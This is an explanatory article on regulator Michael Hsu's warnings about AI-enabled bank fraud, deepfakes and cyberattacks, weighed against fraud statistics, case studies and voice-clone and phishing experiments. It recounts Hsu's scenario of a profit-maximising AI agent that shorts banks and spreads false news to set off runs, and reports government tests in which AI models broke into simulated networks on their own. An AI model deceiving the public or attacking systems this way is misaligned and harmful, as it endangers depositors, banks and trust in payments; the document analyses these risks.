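# Michael Hsu on AI as a weapon: fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks against banks

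## Who Michael Hsu is and what he argued

Michael J. Hsu is an American financial regulator. From May 2021 to February 2025, he ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. In speeches in 2023 and 2024, he warned that criminals would increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to impersonate people, defraud bank customers and attack computer systems. He thought the damage could spread beyond the victims and weaken public trust in banking.

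In November 2024 the OCC supervised more than 1,000 institutions with over $17 trillion in assets, nearly 66 per cent of the assets of all US commercial banks, as Hsu told Congress in *Statement of Michael J. Hsu* (2024). The vast majority held less than $1 billion each, and only 54 held more than $10 billion.

Hsu was Acting Comptroller for his whole term. He explained why in American Banker's *Q&A*, an interview near the end of that term. When the Senate has not confirmed a Comptroller, the first deputy comptroller takes over by law, and the Treasury Secretary chooses the first deputy. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, chose Hsu and told him to do the job in full rather than act as a placeholder. According to his official OCC biography, *Michael J. Hsu*, the post also made him a member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), in which US financial regulators watch for risks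 to the whole financial system.

He came to the job after two decades of bank supervision and crisis work. According to the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering's *Michael J. Hsu* (2025), he supervised the large independent investment banks at the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2004 to 2008, helped set up the Treasury's bank rescue programme during the financial crisis, and later led the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks operating in the United States. Rodney Hood replaced him on 10 February 2025 (OCC, 2025). A 2026 conference listing from OSFF London describes Hsu as a fellow at Cambridge's Judge Business School and the Aspen Institute, and as a policy advisor to Stripe, a payments company, and Anthropic, an AI developer.

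### The first warnings

Hsu outlined the argument in *Tokenization and AI in Banking*, a speech he gave to the American Bankers Association on 16 June 2023. Criminal use of AI was a small part of the speech. About half of it concerned digital tokens that represent assets, and the rest was mostly about banks' own use of AI. He called alignment "the core challenge" with AI because these systems learn from training instead of following explicit instructions, so they may not do what their owners want.

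On fraud, Hsu observed that AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own, can mimic human communication and that running more of them costs little. He did not spell out the economics, but when a scam depends on conversation, the hours of the person conducting it limit the number of victims, and a program that can hold the conversation removes that limit.

He also said that fraud was already rising in all its forms, including cheque fraud, synthetic identities (invented people, often assembled from real and false details) and synthetic media. Synthetic media includes deepfakes, which are audio, video or images made with AI to pass as a real person or event. Cheque fraud is a very old crime, and its inclusion suggests a difficulty with the whole argument, which is that fraud can grow for reasons that have little to do with AI.

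Hsu used stronger language the following spring. In *Elevating Fairness, 2024*, a speech to a community reinvestment conference on 4 April 2024, he said he was concerned about "a potential explosion in AI-driven fraud" and expected the elderly and members of vulnerable communities to suffer disproportionately. He cited a federal estimate that consumers had lost more than $10 billion to fraud in 2023, and attributed the increase to fraudsters' more sophisticated digital tools. He then said that AI was making it easier to produce deepfakes and clone voices, but gave no figure for how much of the $10 billion involved AI.

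The April speech also distinguished authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick the victim into sending money, from payments made without the customer's consent, such as those made with a stolen card. The distinction matters for who bears a loss. In push payment fraud, the order looks genuine to the bank because the victim gives it. Impersonation suits this kind of fraud because the criminal has to persuade a person and need not break into an account. Hsu raised the idea of a British-style rule that would divide the cost of such fraud among firms, with the AI company paying a share.

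He also worried about unequal defences. Community banks, unlike large ones, cannot train fraud-detection models on their own customers' data. Most small banks get their main account and payment software from companies called core processors, so their protection depends heavily on what those suppliers build.

### The speech of 6 June 2024

Hsu's fullest statement on the subject is *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024). He prepared it for a conference on AI and financial stability that the FSOC held with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). He spoke by livestream and released the written remarks to expand on his points (OCC, 2024).

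Hsu began by dividing the risks according to who is using AI and for what. When a bank or company uses AI as a tool, it intends to do something useful, but the danger is that it moves too fast. Competitors rush to keep up, controls lag behind, and problems build up unnoticed until they cause a crisis. He thought this had happened with derivatives before the 2008 crisis and with crypto before the 2022 crash. When a criminal or a hostile state uses AI as a weapon, it intends to do harm. Hsu held that the two dangers need different responses, because a bank can slow its own adoption of AI but not a criminal's.

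Yellen also spoke about AI that day. Banking Dive quoted her on three weaknesses: opaque models, poor risk management and many firms relying on the same data and models. These all concern AI as a tool, whereas Hsu discussed AI as a weapon under the headings of fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation.

Hsu called AI-enabled fraud "a top concern" and tried to show how individual crimes could become a threat to the financial system. Citing a March 2024 Treasury report, he began by saying that cheap and accessible AI tools were rapidly lowering the barriers to crime. His example was voice cloning, which uses AI to produce speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. He said a clone could now fool both relatives and the biometric systems that recognise people by voice, and he pointed to a journalist whose clone had got past her bank's voice check. He added that deepfakes had progressed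 from simple voice tricks to bigger thefts, including a $25 million fraud by video call in Hong Kong.

Cheaper tools should then lead to more fraud. As criminals become more adept, Hsu said, "we should expect an increase in the scale and scope of fraud and scams". As evidence he mentioned FraudGPT, an AI product for criminals that had gone on sale on the dark web, the part of the internet that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach. Its launch suggests that somebody thought criminals would buy it, but is little evidence of how much money anyone stole with it.

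Hsu warned that more fraud could, in turn, bring much larger losses for banks and their customers. This was a forecast, and the speech did not report heavy losses from AI fraud in 2024. He said incidents up to then had "generally" been "manageable from a financial impact standpoint".

Hsu considered the last step the most important. He said that if criminals used AI to commit more fraud, it "could sow the seeds of distrust" in the payment system and in banks generally, well beyond the victims. In his November testimony, he explained why a bank regulator would care more about this distrust than about the losses themselves. Without trust, people and businesses have to worry constantly about their money, payments and savings.

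Hsu thought the distrust had in some ways begun, and cited a survey by Plaid, a company that connects financial apps to bank accounts. Many consumers surveyed, especially younger ones, welcomed friction (a deliberate delay or extra check before a payment or login goes through) if it protected their identity. As Hsu described it, this finding is weak evidence of distrust, because people may want an extra check simply because they like security, not because they have lost faith in their bank.

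Hsu became less certain as his argument proceeded. He stated as fact that AI is lowering barriers, expected more fraud, and said that larger losses and distrust could follow. He did not explain how distrust of payments would cause a financial crisis. The only bank run in the speech results from false information instead.

Hsu said criminals were using AI to write code quickly for sophisticated cyberattacks. He concluded that ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock or steal a victim's data so they can demand payment, were "likely" to become larger and more frequent. He also expected states to make more attempts to penetrate or disable critical infrastructure. He cited, among other sources, a February 2024 Microsoft report, which he said detailed how state-backed hackers were using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

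A cyberattack can cause systemic harm more directly than fraud can, since stopping a large bank from making payments hurts everyone waiting for them. Hsu returned to the subject on 25 October 2024 in *Systemic Risk and Crossing the Hellespont*. RegReport's *OCC developing operational resilience standards proposed rule for critical operations* (2024) quotes him as saying that no cyberattack had yet crippled a critical operation and caused financial instability. He added that there was broad agreement that one could.

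**Disinformation.** The third heading draws on a real event that Hsu had already used in his 2023 speech. In May 2023 a fake Bloomberg account on Twitter posted a picture that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. Verified accounts and Russian state-sponsored media spread it, and share prices fell briefly before the picture was reported to be fake. In 2024 Hsu added that AI had generated it. The episode shows that a fabricated image can move markets, but also that the market recovered once people knew the truth. An old photograph with a false caption might have had the same effect.

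Hsu then offered a scenario of his own, in which somebody programs an AI agent to maximise returns on shares. The agent studies market history and finds that the worst crashes coincide with bank runs, that bank runs coincide with bad news about a bank, and that viral posts spread bad news easily. So it takes short positions in several banks, betting that their shares will fall, and spreads information to set off runs on them. Hsu found this "uncomfortably plausible" given the markets and technology of the day. He compared the scenario to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, and to Skynet, the hostile AI network in the *Terminator* films.

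The scenario is better described as a case of the alignment problem from the 2023 speech than as a use of AI as a weapon. The agent's owner wants a profit and never asks for a bank run, so the AI starts as a tool but ends up causing the harm a weapon would.

The scenario also works only if the agent is free to trade and post in public, nobody stops it, depositors believe its posts, and the banks are weak enough for a rumour to bring them down. Hsu was fairly reassuring about the banks' strength. He told American Banker that after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had found the banks most exposed to severe runs and made them hold stronger reserves of ready money. He thought a public rule was still needed to keep those protections in place.

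### Old scams and the question of how much AI matters

Five weeks after the June speech, Hsu gave AI a smaller part in *Banks' Role in Addressing Fraud Against Consumers* (2024), his remarks of 10 July to a federal commission on financial literacy. He said that AI and other new technologies "may enable" more frequent and sophisticated fraud, and that fraudsters also use "tried and true" scams in which victims pay by cheque or wire transfer. A criminal poses as a business, a government agency or a bank employee and asks for an urgent transfer, and the victim can rarely get the money back. In business email compromise, which targets firms, the criminal poses as an executive or supplier. None of these scams requires AI, although a cloned voice could make the request more convincing.

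In a speech on 3 September 2024, reported in PYMNTS's *OCC's Hsu*, he said that hackers, money launderers and fraudsters had become much more sophisticated and that controls from a couple of years earlier might no longer work. His speech of 11 December, *The Fraud Challenge* (2024), was entirely about fraud but never mentioned AI. It compared fraud to litter. One wrapper on the pavement does little harm, but if everyone walks past it, more appears, and in time people accept a dirty street as normal. His examples were cheques stolen from the post, scams that begin with a text message or social media post, and customers who exploited a fault in JPMorgan's cash machines.

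The December speech strengthens one part of his case and weakens another. If many small frauds can wear down trust, the damage can come before the much larger losses he had forecast in June. But AI is then not essential to the argument, because any kind of fraud could have this effect. AI adds speed, scale and a better disguise.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Hsu gave no numbers or dates for his forecasts, so nobody can call them simply right or wrong, but four are specific enough to compare with what happened.

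| Prediction | Hsu's wording in June 2024 | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams grow in scale and scope | "should expect" | Reports of fraud, and the share that involve AI |
| Banks and customers suffer much larger losses | "could" | Total losses, and losses per case |
| Ransomware attacks become larger and more frequent | "likely" | Counts of attacks and sums paid |
| People lose trust in payments and banking | "could" | Repeated surveys, and changes in how people pay and bank |

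A rise in any of these would fit his forecast but would not prove that AI caused it. Losses could climb because thieves are stealing more cheques from the post, and ransomware could spread because more victims pay. Supporting his claim about AI requires evidence that criminals are using it and succeeding in ways or on a scale they could not have managed before.

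## What fraud records and surveys show for 2023 to 2025

Reported fraud losses in the United States grew by roughly 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, so the increase Hsu expected happened. It is much harder to say how much of it AI caused, partly because the FBI did not start counting complaints that mention AI until 2025.

Two federal agencies publish the main figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports called Consumer Sentinel. The FBI takes complaints about online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The totals below come from the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its annual release (2025), and the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

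| Year | Fraud losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

Adding the two columns would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes IC3 complaints to Consumer Sentinel. The totals also differ in scope. The FTC gathers reports from consumers and from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, consumer groups and companies. The FBI takes complaints from businesses as well as individuals, and its total includes ransomware, extortion and other online crime. Fraud made up about 85 per cent of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

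Both totals depend on who chooses to complain. In *Consumer Protection*, Bagdoyan (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that no government-wide estimate of scams exists and that agencies do not share a definition. The IC3 form has no box for marking a complaint as a scam, so analysts read each account and decide what crime it describes. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, and estimates that the full cost of fraud to consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion. When so few victims report, a small change in their willingness to report can change the totals substantially.

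The FTC attributes the growth in its total since 2020 largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more. The FBI received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and more than a million in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives a figure of 859,532 for 2024. From 2023 to 2025, complaints rose by about 15 per cent and losses by 67 per cent, so the average loss per complaint grew by nearly half, to about $21,000.

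The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. More convincing scams could explain the rise, but so could people becoming less likely to report failed attempts.

### Which frauds grew

If AI were driving the increase, it would likely show up in impersonation fraud, but the evidence there is mixed. The FBI figures show little change in losses from business email compromise, where a cloned voice or fake video of an executive ought to be especially useful. Those losses were $2.95 billion in 2023 and $3.05 billion in 2025. But losses to criminals posing as government officials almost doubled in 2025, from $406 million to $798 million.

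The FTC (2026) recorded less dramatic increases. Losses to government impersonators rose from $789 million to about $920 million. Losses to imposters of every kind reached $3.5 billion in 2025, up from $2.95 billion, but grew more slowly than fraud losses as a whole. Among business impersonators, criminals posing as banks caused the largest losses, often by sending a fake security alert and persuading the customer to move money to "protect" it. These scams bear directly on Hsu's worry about trust because they use the bank's name, but they can work without AI, through an ordinary text message and a human caller.

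Investment fraud added far more to the total. Investment losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, about half of the overall increase. Most of the 2025 losses came from cryptocurrency schemes, in which a criminal befriends the victim online and shows them false profits on a fake trading platform. The FBI attributes these schemes largely to organised crime groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work in scam centres. Hsu's point that an AI agent can hold conversations cheaply plausibly applies here, but these groups could already do so cheaply by using forced labour.

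Older crimes grew too. Losses from credit card and cheque fraud rose by 63 per cent over the two years, nearly as fast as the FBI's total.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI labelled 22,364 of its 1,008,597 complaints for 2025 as AI-related, or about 2 per cent. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses, or about 4 per cent. Losses averaged about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints.

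The average loss in AI-related cases is about twice the average for all cases, almost entirely because of the kinds of fraud involved. Investment scams, which produce very large losses, accounted for $632 million of the AI total. Without investment complaints, the average falls to about $14,500 for AI-related cases and $13,100 for all cases.

Comparing cases within each type of fraud gives no consistent pattern either. The averages below come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints.

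| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related share of losses | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 7.3% | $145,000 | $118,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 1.0% | $224,000 | $123,000 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.9% | $27,000 | $25,000 |

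A few huge thefts could have raised the high business email average, which is based on only 135 complaints. The FBI's breakdown by type is also incomplete. Its rows add up to only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the losses.

Voice cloning, Hsu's main example, accounts for very little of the reported losses. The FBI puts reported losses in 2025 from "distress" scams, in which criminals use a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. People aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of AI-related losses, close to their 37 per cent share of all losses, so the figures do not support Hsu's fear that AI would especially harm older people.

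The FBI calls a complaint AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so its figures miss any AI that the victim did not notice. Someone who spends weeks exchanging messages with a supposed investment adviser has no way of knowing whether a person or a chatbot is writing back. In *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, Qasim, a bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calls the $893 million "likely conservative" for this reason.

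The label can also cover too many complaints. A victim who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme would mention AI even if the criminals had used none. Such sales pitches are common enough that the FTC has sued companies for falsely claiming their AI products would help buyers make money. This mistake is most likely in investment complaints, which dominate the AI total.

AI-related investment losses were $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Some surely do not, but the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI.

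The FBI did not apply the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine yet. Even a sharp rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because people who read more about deepfakes will suspect them more often.

### What banks report

Banks, which can see evidence of fraud that victims cannot, must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect fraud or money laundering. In a November alert, FinCEN (2024) said that reports describing suspected deepfakes had increased in 2023 and 2024, but it gave no number.

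Many of these cases differ from the scams in Hsu's speech. Criminals used AI to alter or create pictures of driving licences and passports, then opened bank accounts in false names. They used some of the accounts to receive and launder money from other crimes, including cheque fraud and authorised push payment fraud. Banks often discovered the fake documents only when they rechecked the paperwork used to open an account.

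The victim of the original crime would never see the fake passport. Someone whose cheque was stolen from the post would report a theft, and the FBI would have no reason to label it AI-related, even though the thief may have needed AI to get the money out. This is probably the strongest reason to think the FBI count misses something important about banks in particular.

The total number of suspicious activity reports is a poor measure of how many deepfakes there are. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed more than 2.193 million reports in 2025, up 7.66 per cent, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Those reports cover every kind of suspicion, and a bank that buys better monitoring software may file more of them even if crime has not risen. FinCEN asked banks to put a standard phrase in reports about deepfakes, which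 makes them easier to count. But it also told banks what to look for, which will probably increase reports even if criminals don't use deepfakes more often.

FinCEN also reviewed nearly 34,000 reports of suspected investment scams and found that the number of reports grew by an average of 10.9 per cent a month, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Banks and other deposit-takers filed about 41 per cent of the reports, covering $6.4 billion in financial activity. The review supports the FBI's finding that investment scams were growing quickly, but it doesn't show what part AI played.

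In Bank Director's 2025 survey, 15 per cent of bank leaders reported that AI-enabled fraud had directly affected their bank or its customers within 18 months. The result shows that the problem had reached ordinary banks. But a "yes" could mean anything from one small attempt to a ruinous theft, and leaders could report only the AI use that their staff recognised.

Britain makes a useful comparison because its banks publish losses from their own confirmed cases, so the figures depend less on victims going to the police. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put total fraud losses at £1.17 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Losses to authorised push payment fraud fell from about £460 million to £451 million, then rose by 12 per cent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. American losses rose by a quarter or more in 2024 while British losses did not rise, even though criminals in both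 countries had the same AI tools and their victims spoke the same language. The tools alone evidently do not determine how much criminals steal, but payment rules and bank controls also differ between the two countries, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI.

### Estimates from firms with something to sell

Some estimates of fraud losses are much larger than the official figures. Hsu cited one from Nasdaq Verafin, that fraud cost the Americas about $150 billion in 2023. The company sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering, so it benefits when banks think the problem is large. Its estimate covers a whole region, includes unreported losses and does not separate out fraud that used AI.

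The company's figure could still be right despite its commercial interest. The FTC, which has no such interest, estimated that American consumers alone could have lost as much as $158.3 billion to fraud in 2023, after adjusting for under-reporting. This similar figure offers only limited support, because it is the top of the FTC's range and depends on uncertain assumptions about how many victims don't report fraud.

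The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, put the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025. This is about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million, and the group's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's total. The group therefore appears to have scaled up the FBI's AI figure to account for under-reporting, so its estimate has all the weaknesses of the FBI's label. The group also presents the $6.3 billion as an addition to its total, whereas the FBI's AI-related losses are already part of the losses for each type of crime.

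In 2024 Deloitte, which advises banks on fraud, projected that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from about $12 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. These totals must include fraud committed without AI, because the 2023 figure nearly matches the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for every kind of internet crime that year. People often repeat the projection as a forecast for AI fraud alone.

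At a steady growth rate, Deloitte's projected rise from $12 billion to $40 billion would reach about $22 billion in 2025. The FBI's total was $20.9 billion, so the projection has held up fairly well as a guess about fraud. That doesn't show that Deloitte was right about the reason. Anyone who assumed that investment scams would keep spreading at their recent pace could have reached a similar number without considering AI.

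Companies that check identities online publish the most alarming counts of deepfakes. Entrust reported an attempt every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 over the year, and Sumsub reported a tenfold rise worldwide between 2022 and 2023. Entrust's figure means little without the number of genuine checks for comparison. A very small count can easily rise tenfold, and a company will also find more deepfakes if it wins new customers or improves its detector. The main limitation is that these firms count only the attempts they caught, which leaves out any deepfake that fooled the software and includes only attempts that cost the bank no more than the price of the check.

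### Ransomware

Hsu said in June 2024 that ransomware attacks were likely to become larger and more frequent. The FBI counts complaints, while FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) draws on reports that financial institutions file. The FinCEN payment totals here come from the Atlanta Fed's summary, *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

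| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware complaints to the FBI | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 |
| Losses in those complaints | $59.6 million | $12.5 million | $32.3 million |
| Ransom payments in FinCEN's data | $1.1 billion | $734 million | series ends in 2024 |

"More frequent" is probably right. Complaints to the FBI rose by 12 per cent in 2024 and 14 per cent in 2025, although FinCEN found 2 per cent fewer incidents in 2024. "Larger" has less support, because total payments fell by a third in 2024. The Atlanta Fed suggests that American and British police action against two ransomware groups may explain the fall. But the typical payment was $155,257 in 2024, up from $122,097 in 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

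The FBI's loss figures do little to settle the matter. They leave out lost business and the cost of repairing systems, and some victims report no loss at all. FinCEN's total for ransom payments leaves out the same costs. A bank that refused to pay a ransom and then couldn't process payments for a week would add nothing to that total, even though it had suffered the kind of attack Hsu worried about.

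FinCEN linked financial firms to 432 incidents and more than $365 million in payments from 2022 to 2024. Manufacturers had slightly more incidents but paid less, about $284 million.

Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, and those 16 recorded no losses. This is very weak evidence that attackers were not using AI, because victims see locked files and a demand for money but seldom learn how the attacker wrote the code.

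### How much of the increase AI could explain

Losses reported to the FBI rose by $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. The $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025 would explain only about 11 per cent of that rise, even if none of those losses would have happened without AI and criminals had used no AI in 2023. Both assumptions exaggerate the effect of AI.

AI could have caused much more of the rise if the FBI's label misses most cases. To explain half of the rise on the same assumptions, AI would have to have caused about $4.2 billion of the losses reported in 2025, nearly five times the labelled amount. This is quite possible. If criminals used chatbots in half of investment fraud by value, the losses would exceed that figure, and few victims would know a chatbot was involved.

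AI can be used in a fraud without causing the loss. A scammer who asks a chatbot to polish a message might have succeeded with clumsier English, and a gang that replaces some of its workers with software may steal the same amount at lower cost. In both cases, complete records would show AI in every fraud, even though losses were no higher than before. But if AI lets scammers target people who weren't previously worth the effort, it may create new victims even though each scam looks familiar.

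Even complete complaint totals cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so requires evidence about methods, such as what investigators find on criminals' computers, and tests of whether people fall for AI-made voices and messages more often than for human ones.

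## What documented cases and tests show

Accounts of individual frauds sometimes show how criminals used AI and whether it helped them. Two of the examples in Hsu's June 2024 speech are documented well enough to examine closely: a video-call fraud in Hong Kong and a journalist's test of her own bank.

### The Hong Kong video call

The victim in Hong Kong was Arup, a London engineering and design firm. It came forward in May 2024, and the South China Morning Post put the loss at HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. Hsu put it at $25 million.

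The fullest official account is the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, which does not name the firm. In January an employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the British head office, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. A police superintendent told reporters that everyone else on the call was an impersonation, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers. The money went to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office, according to the Macao government's public warning about the case, *Beware of Artificial Intelligence Scam*.

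The technology was cruder than it may sound. Police believed the criminals had made the fakes from public video and audio and recorded the meeting in advance. The false finance chief could give orders but not answer questions. The criminals then ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

Verification failed because nobody confirmed the request with the real finance chief through a separate channel, such as a call to a number the firm already had, before the money left. According to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, Arup said its internal systems were not compromised, so stronger computer security would probably have made no difference. Because the firm would not discuss details during the investigation, it is unclear whether its rules let one employee send the whole amount or whether he bypassed them.

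In his speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described an attempted fraud at Ferrari that a simple question stopped. A caller used a clone of the chief executive's voice, including his southern Italian accent, to approach another Ferrari executive. The executive asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer, and the caller failed. The fake was arguably harder to spot than the Arup video because the caller could respond.

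Official counts of deepfake fraud are rare, but Hong Kong police began keeping one in 2023 and had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. One was the Arup fraud. In another, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans in other people's names, in a scheme involving HK$200,000. In the third, a trading company's employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a "fake boss", who told the employee to transfer almost HK$4 million.

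The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in Hong Kong's deepfake scams in early 2024. The police count suggests that any such rise consisted mostly of attempts that failed or that nobody reported to the police as deepfakes. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and one of them accounts for nearly all the money.

### Cloned voices on the bank's phone line

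The journalist in Hsu's speech was Joanna Stern, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal. In 2023 she made a video double of herself with Synthesia, a commercial service, and cloned her voice with another, ElevenLabs. The clone fooled her family and passed her bank's voice check, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The bank's own control failed because it accepted the sound of a customer's voice as proof that the customer was speaking.

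IAPP's *AI voice and video tool creates convincing replicas* quotes Stern as saying her double was convincing in quick sentences but more robotic in longer ones. That weakness may not help a bank much, because a voice check can depend on a single short phrase.

The BBC reporter Shari Vahl ran a similar test on two British banks, Santander and Halifax. As she explained in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, an expert cloned her voice from a radio interview, and she played the clone saying "my voice is my password" over the phone. Both banks' systems accepted it. She first used studio speakers, then got through again at home with an ordinary iPad.

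Vahl was calling from her registered phone number, so a thief would also have needed her unlocked phone. Santander replied that it had seen no fraud from voice identification and that it makes further checks depending on what the caller wants. Halifax defended the method as safer than traditional security questions. That could be true, since criminals can buy or guess the answers to those questions.

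A criminal who gets past the voice check can benefit even if he cannot move money straight away. If he can hear the customer's recent payments over the phone, he can mention them to sound more convincing when he calls the customer posing as the bank. Vahl had recently interviewed a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions.

Neither reporter stole anything or tested enough banks to estimate a failure rate. There is also a selection problem, because reporters are less likely to publish a story about a clone that a bank rejects.

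### How often people fall for fakes

The Arup fraud shows that a deepfake can help criminals steal a very large sum, and reporters have used cloned voices to pass some banks' checks over the phone. Experiments can measure how often fakes succeed, but only under the conditions the researchers set, and they can't measure how often criminals try.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) asked listeners to judge whether voices were human or AI-generated. The listeners judged 58 per cent of the voice clones to be human, compared with 62 per cent of the real voices. For AI voices that did not copy a particular person, the figure was 41 per cent.

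The listeners also took more than a third of genuine recordings for fakes, which may matter as much as their results on clones. This gives some support to Hsu's worry about trust, since a customer who cannot tell a real bank employee from a clone may reasonably refuse to talk to either. But people in an experiment about fake voices are listening for fakes, and they probably doubt real ones more than they would at home.

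To impersonate someone, a cloned voice must also sound like that particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was its clone, listeners judged the voices to be the same person's about 80 per cent of the time. In a separate task, they correctly identified AI voices about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

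These listeners did not know the speakers. A mother may recognise her son's voice better than a stranger would, but a caller who says he has been in a car crash gives her little time to listen carefully.

The most useful experiment on written messages compares AI with skilled people. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link, to 101 participants in four groups. Of those who received a generic email, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails that human experts had tailored to each person and for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. It was 56 per cent when a person checked and corrected the AI's work.

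AI therefore did about as well as the experts, at least with 2024 models. The groups averaged only 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. Personal emails worked much better than generic ones, whether AI or human experts wrote them.

AI's advantage is therefore likely to be the low cost that Hsu pointed to in 2023, not greater persuasiveness. The experiment also did not measure how many people would have gone on to lose money after clicking a link.

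### From writing code to breaking into networks

Hsu had less evidence about cyberattacks in 2024, and it was that criminals were using AI to write code quickly. But an intruder also has to find a weakness, get in, move from one machine to another and reach something valuable, and in 2024 a skilled person still had to direct most of that work.

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic began a tightly controlled release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company warned that the model could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions, according to Axios' *AI's threat to your money*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street's biggest firms to a meeting about AI-powered attacks on bank systems and how to prevent them.

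Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent about the model on 3 June. By her account, Anthropic had at first shared the model only with a small group of organisations so they could secure critical software, and expected other developers to have similar models within 18 months. She also cited Federal Reserve research that found nearly all major financial institutions share many critical cloud and security suppliers. An attacker who broke into one of those suppliers could disrupt many banks without attacking any of them directly.

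The meeting shows how seriously officials took the threat, but it is not independent evidence of what the model could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, provides better evidence by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

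AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security controls. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers planned for likely attacks, put the design through a security review and planted no deliberate way in, so a model had to find its own route.

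AISI reported on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy test in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

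Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a bank:

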